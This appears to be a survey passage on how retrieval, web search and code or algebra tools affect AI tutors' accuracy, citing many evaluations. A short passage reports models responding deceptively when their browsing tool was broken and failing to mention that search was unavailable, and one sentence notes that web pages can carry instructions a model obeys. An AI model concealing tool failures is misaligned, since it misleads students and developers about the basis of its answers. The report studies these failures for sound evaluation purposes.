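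GraphRAG does better than vector search on broad questions. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) compared it with OpenAI's vector search on 3,176 questions about novels, histories, a microbiology textbook and computer science monographs. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, picked the better of each pair of answers. Vector search was best for specific facts. But on questions that spanned a section of a novel, its win rate for faithfulness to the reference answer was 13%, compared with 78% for the version of GraphRAG that searches summaries of the whole text. GraphRAG used 10 to 20 times the resources of vector search. The test may also favor GraphRAG somewhat, because GPT-4.1 also worked from summaries when it wrote the broadest questions.

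Some questions have to be rewritten before a search can find the right material. About 35% of the forum questions collected for *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* concerned a particular exercise, and many gave only its number, such as "P2 Q10". Embedding search works poorly on these labels because they carry so little meaning, and keyword search fails because students abbreviate them in too many ways. The developers used a small model to convert each label to a standard form, then ordinary code to look up the exercise in a question bank. The conversion was right for 91% to 100% of posts, depending on the type of question.

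Follow-ups such as "can you give an example?" have the same weakness, since they don't name their topic. Beacon rewrites each one as a self-contained question for the search but keeps the student's own words for the reply. When CourseChat started taking the topic from recent dialogue, the share of follow-ups searched under the intended topic rose from 23–40% to 90–100% in five courses, with no change of language model. The earlier figures come from a test of the topic software alone and the later ones from the live system, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

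### How closely the model should follow the passage

A tutor that sticks to the textbook isn't necessarily a better tutor. Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, gave an early demonstration of this trade-off. They sampled 554 posts by students on the discussion board of Math Nation, an online math platform, and kept the 51 factual or conceptual questions that made sense on their own, such as "what is monomial". Software found the closest section of an open prealgebra textbook by cosine similarity. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered each question under three levels of guidance:

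- **None.** The model saw no textbook section.
- **Low.** The prompt included the section and said that its examples and language might help, but "only if it is relevant".
- **High.** The prompt included the section with the instruction "Reference content from this textbook section in your response".

Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the replies, with three or four of them rating each question. They preferred the low-guidance replies to both alternatives, and ranked the high-guidance replies no better than those written without the textbook. They judged the high-guidance replies the most grounded in the book, so following the book more closely did not make a reply more useful to them.

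Poor search results may explain this, although the relevance of the retrieved section had no significant relationship with the raters' preferences. Three of the authors judged 71% of the retrieved sections to be at least on the right topic, but only 33% to be partly relevant or better. For two questions in three, the high-guidance prompt therefore instructed the model to use a section that was of little help. It is also unclear why raters liked the low-guidance replies, which were not significantly more grounded than replies written without the book. The raters agreed poorly on groundedness, as did the authors on relevance. The study measured adults' preferences, not errors, so it doesn't show which instruction made the tutor most accurate.

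Bailenson and colleagues did measure accuracy, using a much stronger model, GPT-5. On their 231 test questions, it scored 89–90% when the prompt told it to prioritize the index but allowed it to draw on its training as well. When the prompt restricted it to the index, it scored 84–87%, slightly below the 87–88% it scored with no index. The restriction seems to have prevented some correct answers that the model could have given without the index.

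The same team's classroom study appears to show the opposite, but it doesn't establish which version makes fewer errors on ordinary questions. Each week for eight weeks, students questioned the more permissive version about the readings until it gave a wrong answer. At the end, 89 students each picked their worst example and put the same question to the index-only version. They judged 62 of the original answers to be egregious hallucinations, but only 29 of the new ones. The students had chosen these questions because the permissive version failed on them, so a second attempt by either version would probably look better. The study did not test a second attempt by the permissive version.

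A stricter instruction is most useful when the course materials conflict with the model's own answer. Jain and colleagues tested this with 3,005 questions about textbooks containing deliberately altered facts. One book, for example, was changed to say that night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light. Answers counted as correct if they followed the book. GraphRAG's local search, which retrieves the part of the graph closest to the question, was the most accurate. A tutor has to follow the materials this closely to teach a course's version of the standard deviation, but it will then repeat a misprint too. No blanket instruction handles both cases. A more cautious design would have the tutor point out the conflict and report it to the instructor, who can then correct the slide or confirm the convention.

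### How often the search has to succeed

Retrieval can lower accuracy, because a wrong passage can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Suppose a tutor is right 85% of the time without retrieval, 95% with the right passage and 70% with a wrong one. These numbers are invented, but a developer can measure the real ones. If the search succeeds on a share p of questions, retrieval helps when

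0.95p + 0.70(1 − p) > 0.85

which means p must be greater than 0.15/0.25, or 60%. If only a third of the passages were right, as in the Math Nation study, accuracy would fall to about 78%.

The threshold depends on the model and the instructions. If a stronger model were right 92% of the time without retrieval and the other two figures stayed the same, the search would have to succeed on more than 88% of questions. This may be why retrieval helped GPT-4o much more than GPT-5 in the Stanford tests. With the original model, if a lighter instruction made bad passages less harmful, so that accuracy with them was 80% instead of 70%, the search would have to succeed on only a third of questions.

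How good a search must be to be worth running also depends on the kind of question. A tutor can almost never give the correct deadline without the syllabus, so even a poor search is worth running. When a student asks about the quadratic formula, a search adds little and can make the answer worse.

A developer can measure how wrong passages affect a tutor by removing the right passage from the index and letting the search return the next best one. Random passages would make the tutor look more robust than it is, because a model answering a statistics question can more easily ignore a page on photosynthesis than a page on the wrong kind of standard deviation.

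### Accuracy with and without retrieval

Only a few studies of course tutors ran a comparison without retrieval. The table shows three that did.

| Study and model | Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailenson and colleagues, GPT-4o | 231 multiple-choice questions | 67–69% correct | 83–88% correct |
| Bailenson and colleagues, GPT-5 | The same questions | 87–88% correct | 84–90% correct |
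| O'Dell and DeOrio, GPT-4 | 340 forum questions | 70% correct, 26% helpful | 77–80% correct, 70% helpful |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 477 textbook questions | 0.475 word overlap | 0.514–0.552 word overlap |

The Stanford index raised GPT-4o's score by up to 19 points, but a change to the prompt produced most of that gain without the index. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to answer as a representative of the lab, with no documents attached, its score rose to 81%. When a tutor is tested with and without retrieval, the prompt for the no-retrieval version should therefore at least name the course. Otherwise, the comparison will attribute to retrieval a gain that one sentence in the prompt could produce. Asking GPT-5 to answer as a representative of the lab did not raise its score, and the index helped it answer at most about seven more of the 231 questions.

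In the web systems course, the bots with course documents outscored ChatGPT by much more on helpfulness than on correctness. When one student asked whether the timestamps on a web page had to update in real time, ChatGPT discussed the merits of each option, while the course bots said that the project did not require it. Instructors graded correctness on the question alone, and some long ChatGPT replies passed because they listed every possible answer. The course bots' prompt also included a description of the projects and an instruction to keep replies short. ChatGPT had neither, so an unknown part of the 44-point gap in helpfulness comes from the prompt.

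The textbook result is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues scored each answer by the words it shared with a reference answer, which GPT-4o-mini had written from the textbook page. A model with that page in its prompt will use more of the same words, whether or not its mathematics improves. The comparison between models is more informative. With retrieval, the score for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model the team ran on its own hardware, rose from 0.276 to 0.384, a larger gain than GPT-4o-mini's.

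Older results look more impressive. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* cites work by Hicke and colleagues in which retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy on introductory programming course questions from 0.40 to 0.73. But that measure combined factual correctness with groundedness, which is hard to achieve without documents.

Most published figures for course tutors have no baseline at all:

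- *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* reports correct and helpful replies to 83.5% of 91 forum posts. The developers had excluded every post with an image, 238 of the 620 they collected.
- Gray and Hobbs cite an accuracy of 88% for another team's chatbot in a databases course. They evaluated Beacon itself through questionnaires and interviews.
- Ostrowska and colleagues report faithfulness scores of up to 0.98, which measure agreement with the retrieved text.
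- Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Engineering Education*, sampled 260 of 27,242 exchanges with a tutor for circuit analysis and signal processing. They found factual errors in 5.8% and wrong judgments of student work in 5.4%.

These figures measure a tutor's overall quality and don't show how much of it comes from retrieval. Xie and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the model's difficulty in checking numbers and specialized facts without other tools, and they plan to add a Python environment. They also warn that gaps in the course materials raise the risk of hallucination.

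### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation lets a student check the tutor's answer, as long as the cited page supports the claim. Software can confirm that the page was among the search results and that any quotation matches the text word for word. These checks catch invented page numbers, but not misreadings of the source. In a trial for CourseChat, a candidate model had to supply exact quotations with its answers to 12 test cases. Nine answers passed the automatic checks, but one of them contained a materially wrong claim. Reviewers also found that the model had presented a qualified benefit of holding cash as guaranteed.

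In Wright's test, 11 of the 59 answers based on retrieved passages contained claims that the passages did not support. A better search wouldn't have prevented most of these errors, because in nine of the 11 the search had found the right material and the model had added details of its own. Wright suspects that the model does this because the excerpts lack their surrounding text. The count depends on a single judge model, which Wright had checked on only four answers, but the method is worth copying. When a tutor gives a wrong answer, the developer should read the retrieved passages first. If the right passage is missing, the search needs work. Otherwise, the problem lies in the instructions or the model, and a new embedding model won't help.

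Bailenson and colleagues plan to go further and try showing students the retrieved passages without a generated summary. This prevents the model from distorting the passages, but it also leaves students without an explanation.

### Declining when nothing fits

A similarity search always returns something, even if the index contains nothing relevant. Beacon, for example, passes the seven closest passages to the model however poor the match, and relies on an instruction not to speculate. An application can instead set a relevance floor, a minimum score, and discard passages that fall below it. In CourseChat, each course sets its own floor, and students can raise it but not lower it. If the floor is too low, misleading passages get through, but raising it too far makes the tutor refuse questions that the materials answer. This second problem occurred in the citation trial, where the checks withheld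 three of the 12 answers. Two were rightly withheld for lack of evidence, but the third was a response to an answerable follow-up question.

Telling a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer is not enough to prevent errors. O'Dell and DeOrio gave their course bots this instruction, and about a fifth of the replies were still wrong. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering on Korean policy reports, summarizes earlier research in which models with retrieved documents were often either overconfident or overcautious. Adding search can make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer. Models also sometimes decline a question and then answer it anyway, so graders need a separate category for these replies.

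Retrieval seems to change how a model declines to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses questions whose answers lie in pages newer than the models' stated training data. Without retrieval, 32.4% of responses rejected the premise of the question. With a single search, this fell to 13.8%, and most model families mainly responded with some form of "I don't know". For a student who asks about a project added this semester, "I can't find that in the course materials" is a much better reply than "That project doesn't exist".

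Keyword search may make a gap in the materials easier to notice. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. A system using hybrid search refused 76.7% of these questions and gave an unsupported wrong answer to 12.8%. A system whose model searched for explicit combinations of words refused 82.8% and gave an unsupported wrong answer to 8.3%. The paper attributes the improvement to the fact that repeatedly failing to find the required words is a clear sign that the evidence is missing, whereas hybrid search may still return related text.

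A developer can run the same test on a course by deleting the passages that answer a set of known questions and asking those questions again. The test should also include questions whose passages are still in the index, because otherwise a tutor that refuses every question would get a perfect score.

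## Searching the open web

When the course materials don't contain an answer, a tutor can search the web instead of declining. The web covers far more than any course index, but no instructor has approved the pages. The developer can correct a wrong slide but not a wrong web page, and doesn't control how pages are ranked. The same question may bring up a different page tomorrow, so a repeated test may not use the same documents. The application should therefore save the pages behind each reply, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether an error came from the page or from the model.

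### From the question to a cited answer

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed searches from beginning to end. They studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company.

The model first decides whether to search. OpenAI makes search available to all ChatGPT models by default, but they may not use it. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the 1,000 shared prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825. Instructions affect how often a model searches, but less than the choice of model does. The older o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat itself.

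The model then writes a query. Nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 words, but almost all queries had fewer than 15. Models often send several queries for one question and add names, dates and places as results come in. They also take words from earlier in the conversation, so if a student asks "was he right about that?", the query can include the person's name. A student's earlier mistake can also get into the query.

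The search engine returns few pages per query, on average 5 for DeepSeek and 14 for ChatGPT. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's.

Finally, the model combines what it found with what it learned in training and adds citations. Amani and colleagues split the answers into individual claims and found that at least 15–20% were not supported by any page the search returned. On ChatGPT, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. A student can't easily tell which sentences came from the model's memory, because they appear in the same paragraph as the cited ones.

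### Questions that call for a search

Web search is the right tool for events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as this month's interest rate decision in an economics class. It also suits topics outside the syllabus. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), teachers in Sierra Leone who had a chatbot said a main reason they still used web search was that the web had content the chatbot lacked.

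Search is also useful for checking the sources cited in a student's essay. The tutor can look up whether an article exists and what it argues, though the citation results below show that finding the article is easier than working out what it argues.

Searching the web is a poor way to settle a course convention, such as which version of the standard deviation to use, because the web contains both. Searching also adds less on familiar topics. Amani and colleagues tested four models, and all four scored higher for factuality on prompts they answered without searching than on prompts where they searched. The unsearched prompts were probably easier, and the study didn't test whether searching would have improved those answers too.

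### Factual errors with search on and off

The following tests measure general question answering, not tutoring.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares error rates in models' long factual answers with browsing on and off. An older reasoning model, o3, split each answer into claims and checked them on the web. Search helped most with biographies, which are full of rare facts that models learn badly. On questions about broad concepts, the error rate for gpt-5-thinking was already 1.1% without search and fell only to 0.7% with it.

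The same model does worse on real ChatGPT prompts. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong even with browsing on.

With search, a model can correctly answer nearly all short questions that have a single answer. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 95.1% with search. This is close to the highest achievable score, because about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong.

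HalluHard itself is much harder. Its three-turn conversations cover law, medicine, research papers and programming, and outside programming a claim fails if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Search halved the failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose slightly with search in two cases, Opus on programming (25.7% to 29.0%) and GPT-5.2-thinking on law (33.5% to 35.6%), though chance could explain both. These figures overstate how often the models said something false, because a true claim with the wrong citation also fails. A model without search has to cite from memory, so part of the improvement is in citations rather than facts.

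Search helps most with questions about recent news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles over two weeks in February 2026. Turning search off lowered the chatbots' accuracy on the US and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. With search on, accuracy was 16–17 points lower when the chatbots had to answer without multiple-choice options, which is closer to what a student asks of a tutor.

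| Test | Measure | Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (OpenAI, August 2025) | Claims with an error | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| | | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| HalluHard (Fan and colleagues, February 2026) | Claims or programming answers that fail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| | | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Same-day news (Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026) | Wrong answers | Leading chatbots | 39–49% | 3–11% |
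| Users' own prompts (Amani and colleagues, 2026) | Factuality out of 5, higher is better | GPT-5.3-chat | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| | | Grok-4.3 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| | | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

The last four rows cover only the prompts for which each model chose to search, so they can't be used to rank the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most often, but its factuality score fell by 0.12. This is weak evidence that search harms its answers, because the drop is small and the judge model came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time.

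Evidence for newer models is thinner. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports that search added 34 to 76 points for four mid-2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The test comes from a vendor with a commercial interest, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement, but neither separates answers with search from answers without it. Newer models also don't always store more knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

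The difference between a model's memory and search scores on the FACTS benchmark is not the effect of turning search on, because the scores come from separate parts of the benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the search part uses questions about rare subjects and questions that take several steps. The comparison in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* is therefore misleading. It lists Claude 4.5 Opus at 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, and concludes that newsrooms should use search by default.

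### The missing test in tutoring

No published study appears to compare an AI tutor, or other assistant built for students, with and without web search. The closest studies compare a chatbot with a search engine. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), one group of students used ChatGPT and another used Google with its AI features disabled. This comparison can't show what search adds to a chatbot.

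The gain is likely to be smaller in tutoring than in the news test, because many students ask about well-documented topics or about their own work. A history tutor that helps with research essays might gain much more than an algebra tutor. Developers who run the comparison should therefore report separate results for recent events, topics outside the syllabus and ordinary course questions.

### Errors that a search can introduce

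The most common failure in the news test was a search that missed the right page. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors. In 38.8%, the search found nothing adequate, and in another 32.7%, the model answered from a page on the same topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. In one case, Indian sailors made up 7% of the world's merchant crews according to a BBC Hindi article, but models gave the 10–12% figure from English-language pages. A tutor that made this mistake could tell a student that a correct answer from the assigned article was wrong.

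Accuracy on the Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other languages, and models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their queries from the United States, which may have worsened the Hindi results. Still, a developer whose students don't write in English should test the search in the students' language.

Some web pages are unreliable, and a model can repeat their claims confidently. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 712 questions on politics, health and the environment through four AI search engines. A detection tool classified about 16% of the distinct pages they cited as AI-generated. Such pages may be accurate, and detectors make mistakes, but a tutor that cites one may present another model's error as independent evidence. Ordinary factuality tests may miss this problem because, as *Assessing Web Search Credibility and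 Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) points out, they typically treat all retrieved sources as equally reliable.

Citations often point to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. On HalluHard's questions about research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited sources still didn't support 51.6% of the model's claims, down from 73.8% without search. Search helped Claude Opus 4.5 more, cutting unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A student who checks only that the article exists will miss most of these errors.

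How often a model cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the news test, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Similarly, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that among the AI summaries above Google's search results for health questions, those without citations scored about as well on physicians' criteria as those with them.

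False premises are a particular danger in tutoring because students ask questions when they have misunderstood something. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 news questions, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organization. Accuracy for four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The models tended to search for information that fitted the question instead of checking its premise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but reached the right answer only 46% of the time. In tutoring, a flag is useful even without the right answer because it shows the student which belief to reconsider. The application could also check the premise with a separate search. For "Why did Germany sign the Treaty of Versailles in 1918?", it would first run a neutral query about the date.

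An accurate page can still be too advanced for the student. Someone who asks why the sample variance formula divides by n − 1 may get an explanation from a graduate textbook. OpenAI's tests of how GPT-6 Astra behaves with users under 18 cover risks such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance, but not whether a fourteen-year-old can follow an explanation.

A web page can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, and newer models resist this better but not perfectly.

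Finally, the search may fail. When OpenAI gave models a broken browsing tool, o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases, and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. In a similar test a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that search was unavailable. The application can detect a search error and notify the student directly, without relying on the model.

### Restricting and checking the sources

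A developer can limit the search to a list of allowed sites, such as encyclopedias, museums, universities and government agencies. For health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* recommends the milder step of preferring academic and government sites, but did not test it. A list should keep out many unreliable pages, and the developer can choose sites that suit the students' age. However, searching fewer pages could make failed searches more common, and some of the best sites may be unavailable. The BBC restricts automated access to its articles, and three of the six chatbots in the news test cited it in less than 1% of their answers. Before relying on a list, a developer should check that the search tool can open the sites on it, then run the same questions with and without the restriction.

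Another option is to require two sources for each important claim. If one page in twenty has a date wrong and the errors are independent, both pages will be wrong only one time in 400. But errors get copied from one web page to another, so the real figure could be much closer to one in twenty. In the news test, chatbots from different companies often made the same wrong substitution, which suggests a second search may lead to the same mistake.

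In a related method, a model checks a finished statement against search results. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), adding search results helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct false statements, though stronger models gained less. This result supports checking a tutor's draft in a second pass, but it doesn't show that requiring two sources is better than requiring one.

The tutor can also show the student the quoted passage beside the claim. As with course materials, checking that the quoted words appear in the source rules out invented quotations, but the tutor can still misread the passage. CourseChat's trial did not test whether students would notice a misreading.

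An automatic check for misreadings may work better when it can read the whole page instead of only the snippet a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues compared automatic judges with human readers on about 120 claims. A judge that could open the full source agreed with the readers on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for a judge that saw only snippets. With so few claims, the difference could be due to chance, but a snippet can easily omit a qualification such as "in patients over 65".

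## Running code and algebra software

A web search can find the formula for a standard deviation, but it can't apply the formula to the numbers in a student's homework. A tutor can do this by running code or algebra software, which doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. The model still has to turn the problem into a program and explain the result, and it can make errors in both steps.

### Handing over the calculation

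*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes code execution as a loop. The model writes code, an interpreter runs it and returns the output, and the model then either writes more code or gives its final answer.

Suppose a taxi charges $5 plus $3 per mile, and a student asks how far $26 will go. The model writes the equation 3x + 5 = 26 and a line of code that solves it. The software returns 7. The model then explains that the student should subtract the fixed charge, then divide the rest by the price per mile.

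The method dates from 2023, when program-aided language models (PAL) solved word problems by writing Python programs for an interpreter to run. A year later, ToRA trained open models to alternate between written reasoning and calls to algebra software.

AI tutors that run code for calculation and algebra mostly use two Python libraries, NumPy and SymPy. NumPy calculates with decimal approximations, while SymPy, a computer algebra system, manipulates symbols exactly. For √8, NumPy returns 2.828... and SymPy returns 2√2. The decimal is usually needed for science tutoring, and the exact form is usually needed for algebra.

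A chatbot can include code in its reply without having run it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chatbots without an interpreter that displayed invented output beneath their code, in one case after a user had pasted in a table of data and asked for correlations. Even code that does run may not calculate the answer. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) examined programs that five models wrote for math problems. Some programs skipped the calculation and returned a number that the model had come up with itself, including 16% of those written by StarCoder2, an open model. The application should therefore take results only from the interpreter's log, and the developer should read a sample of the programs.

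### Khanmigo's Math Agent

Khan Academy first gave Khanmigo a calculator. According to *Why We're Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*, Khanmigo sends numerical problems to the calculator and sometimes tells the student that it is "doing math". In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, DiCerbo reports that Khanmigo became more accurate in geometry, calculus and trigonometry when it was later able to work with symbols, but gives no figures.

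Udeshi and colleagues describe the current design. When a student writes to Khanmigo during a practice exercise, the application does the following:

1. It moderates the student's message.
2. It passes the conversation to the Python Math Agent, a separate language model component that can run the student's mathematics in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with NumPy and SymPy. The agent looks for mathematical errors.
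3. It adds the agent's findings to the tutor's context, next to the exercise the student is working on.
4. The tutor model writes the reply.

The application runs the agent on every message in a math course, so the mathematics is checked even when the tutor model is overconfident. With an ordinary tool call, the tutor model would decide whether to check. For problems that students bring from elsewhere, a reasoning model first writes a solution and step-by-step hints for the tutor to consult.

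The tutor receives the findings as text and may still use them badly. When Khan Academy introduced the calculator, it noted that Khanmigo sometimes misjudged a student's work even after calculating correctly.

Khan Academy hasn't published a comparison with and without the Math Agent in math courses, so how much it reduces errors is unknown. Udeshi and colleagues report experiments that shortened the agent's output, narrowed its guidance, switched it off in non-math courses or changed its model, mostly to make replies faster or to stop the tutor giving away answers, but none that removed it from math courses. The math error rate isn't among the significant changes reported for these experiments, but this is weak evidence that it stayed the same, because the judge misses many errors.

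The closest evidence is that next-item correctness rose by 3.4%, with a margin of error of the same size, when the agent moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. This suggests that better findings from the agent help students a little, but it doesn't show what the tool adds, because a poor agent might be worse than none. Comparing results with and without the tool should be easy, since Khan Academy's system already lets researchers remove a step from the workflow for a random share of conversations.

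*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* describes a working system for university homework but leaves connecting it to algebra software for future work.

### What algebra software adds to strong and weak models

Better evidence on algebra software comes from research mathematics. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, gave 15 AI systems 133 problems based on recent papers. Each system tried every problem once without tools and once with SageMath, a free algebra system that works through Python. When using SageMath, the AI systems could make up to 15 tool calls per problem and look up documentation. All 15 solved more problems with tools, and the average improvement was 9.7 percentage points.

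| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 27.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 3.8 |

Qwen's gain is 37 problems, far more than chance would produce. The smallest gain, 1.5 points for Kimi K2.7, is two problems and could easily be due to chance.

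Weaker models could gain the most, but only if they could write code that ran. Grok 4.3 started almost level with Qwen but gained little because it repeatedly wrote whole programs on one line in a form that Python can't read. It produced 248 of the study's 336 syntax errors. Another 664 errors came from programs that used undefined variables, typically ones from an earlier run, even though variables weren't kept between runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 made this mistake 151 times, and Claude Opus 4.7 never made it.

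The models also differed in how often they recovered from a failed call. The next call succeeded 69–77% of the time for five systems, including GPT-5.5, but 16% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5. The strongest systems typically finished within three or four rounds, and Snopov and Magai suggest that these systems used SageMath mainly to check answers they had already reached. DeepSeek-V3.2 used up its whole allowance on 90 of the 133 problems.

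A tutor built on a cheap model could therefore gain a lot or almost nothing from algebra software. Before judging the tutor's replies, the developer should count how many of its programs run and check what the model does after an error message. Some failures to run have simple fixes. For example, the developer could make the application keep variables between runs, or tell the model that it doesn't.

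The savings may also be smaller than they look. Qwen with SageMath solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 did alone, but it used more than 200,000 tokens per problem, about 99 times as many as it used without tools. GPT-5.5 with tools solved more problems than Qwen with SageMath and used 34,000 tokens per problem. Qwen's tokens would have to cost about a seventh as much as GPT-5.5's for the two models to cost the same per problem when both use tools.

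These gains are probably larger than an AI tutor would get. Snopov and Magai kept only problems that suited SageMath, and they note that the documentation, the instructions and the repeated attempts may account for part of the improvement. School problems are also much easier. A strong model solves nearly all of them without help, so the software has little to correct, and a small model on an algebra course is more likely to benefit. Tools also sometimes hurt, since four problems were solved only by systems without them.

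A tutor can use SymPy to compare a student's answer with the key. SymPy subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies, and if the result is zero, the two are equal. This works for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, but simplification can fail on harder expressions. In the study, three language models reviewed the answers that the software had rejected and accepted 31% of them. A tutor should therefore treat a failed match as "not yet known", because marking it wrong would reject some correct answers.

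Giving a model the correct result of a calculation doesn't always fix its answer, even when miscalculation caused the error. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested models on predicting what a program would output. A calculation tool resolved 58% of the failures caused by miscalculation. In some of the other cases, the model received the correct number and then made a new mistake.

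### Correct code for the wrong problem

*SemOPT* (2026), a paper on programs for optimization problems, distinguishes code that fails to run from code that runs but doesn't represent the problem. A failed run produces an error message, so the model can try again, but a program that solves the wrong problem produces a number that looks ordinary.

Take a student who has to find the standard deviation of 4, 7, 9 and 12. The mean is 8, and the squared distances from it are 16, 1, 1 and 16, which add up to 34. NumPy's standard deviation function divides by the number of values unless told otherwise:

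√(34 / 4) ≈ 2.92

A course on samples divides by one less than the number of values:

√(34 / 3) ≈ 3.37

Suppose a course uses the sample standard deviation, and a student correctly answers 3.37 for the data 4, 7, 9 and 12. The tutor runs `np.std([4, 7, 9, 12])`, gets 2.92 and wrongly tells the student to check the calculation. The code ran correctly, but `np.std` computes the population standard deviation by default. Adding `ddof=1` would have given 3.37, but the model has to know that this course needs it.

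Several other defaults can cause the same trouble:

| Task | What Python returns | What a course may expect |
|---|---|---|
| `np.std([4, 7, 9, 12])` | 2.92 | 3.37, the sample formula |
| `np.log(100)` | 4.61, the natural logarithm | 2, the logarithm to base 10 |
| `np.sin(30)` | −0.99, with the angle in radians | 0.5, with the angle in degrees |
| `round(2.5)` | 2, since ties go to the even number | 3 |
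| `(-8) ** (1/3)` | A complex number, about 1 + 1.73i | −2 |

A developer can prevent most of these errors by giving the model a few small functions named after the course's own formulas, such as `sample_standard_deviation`, instead of the whole library. Retrieval can also supply the convention if it runs before the model writes the code. It is worth testing the tool on a few dozen problems from the course's answer key before students use it, because a wrong default will give wrong answers to every problem that depends on it.

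Word problems are harder to protect from errors because the model has to translate each one into code separately. Suppose a shirt costs $21 after a 30% discount and the question asks for the original price. A program that adds 30% to $21 returns $27.30, but the right answer is 21 / 0.7, or $30. The model can catch this mistake by having the program take 30% off $27.30, which gives $19.11 instead of $21. This kind of check won't catch the standard deviation error, since 2.92 is the correct answer to a different question, and it won't catch a misreading that the model repeats in the check.

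Models can't be relied on to detect a result that looks wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and secretly altered the interpreter's output. The main condition changed the number by 1% to 100% and sometimes also reversed its sign. The models passed on the altered number in 35.5% of cases. On problems they could solve correctly without the tool, the rate was still 33.5%, ranging from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. When the alteration was larger, up to a hundredfold, the models still passed on about a quarter of the results.

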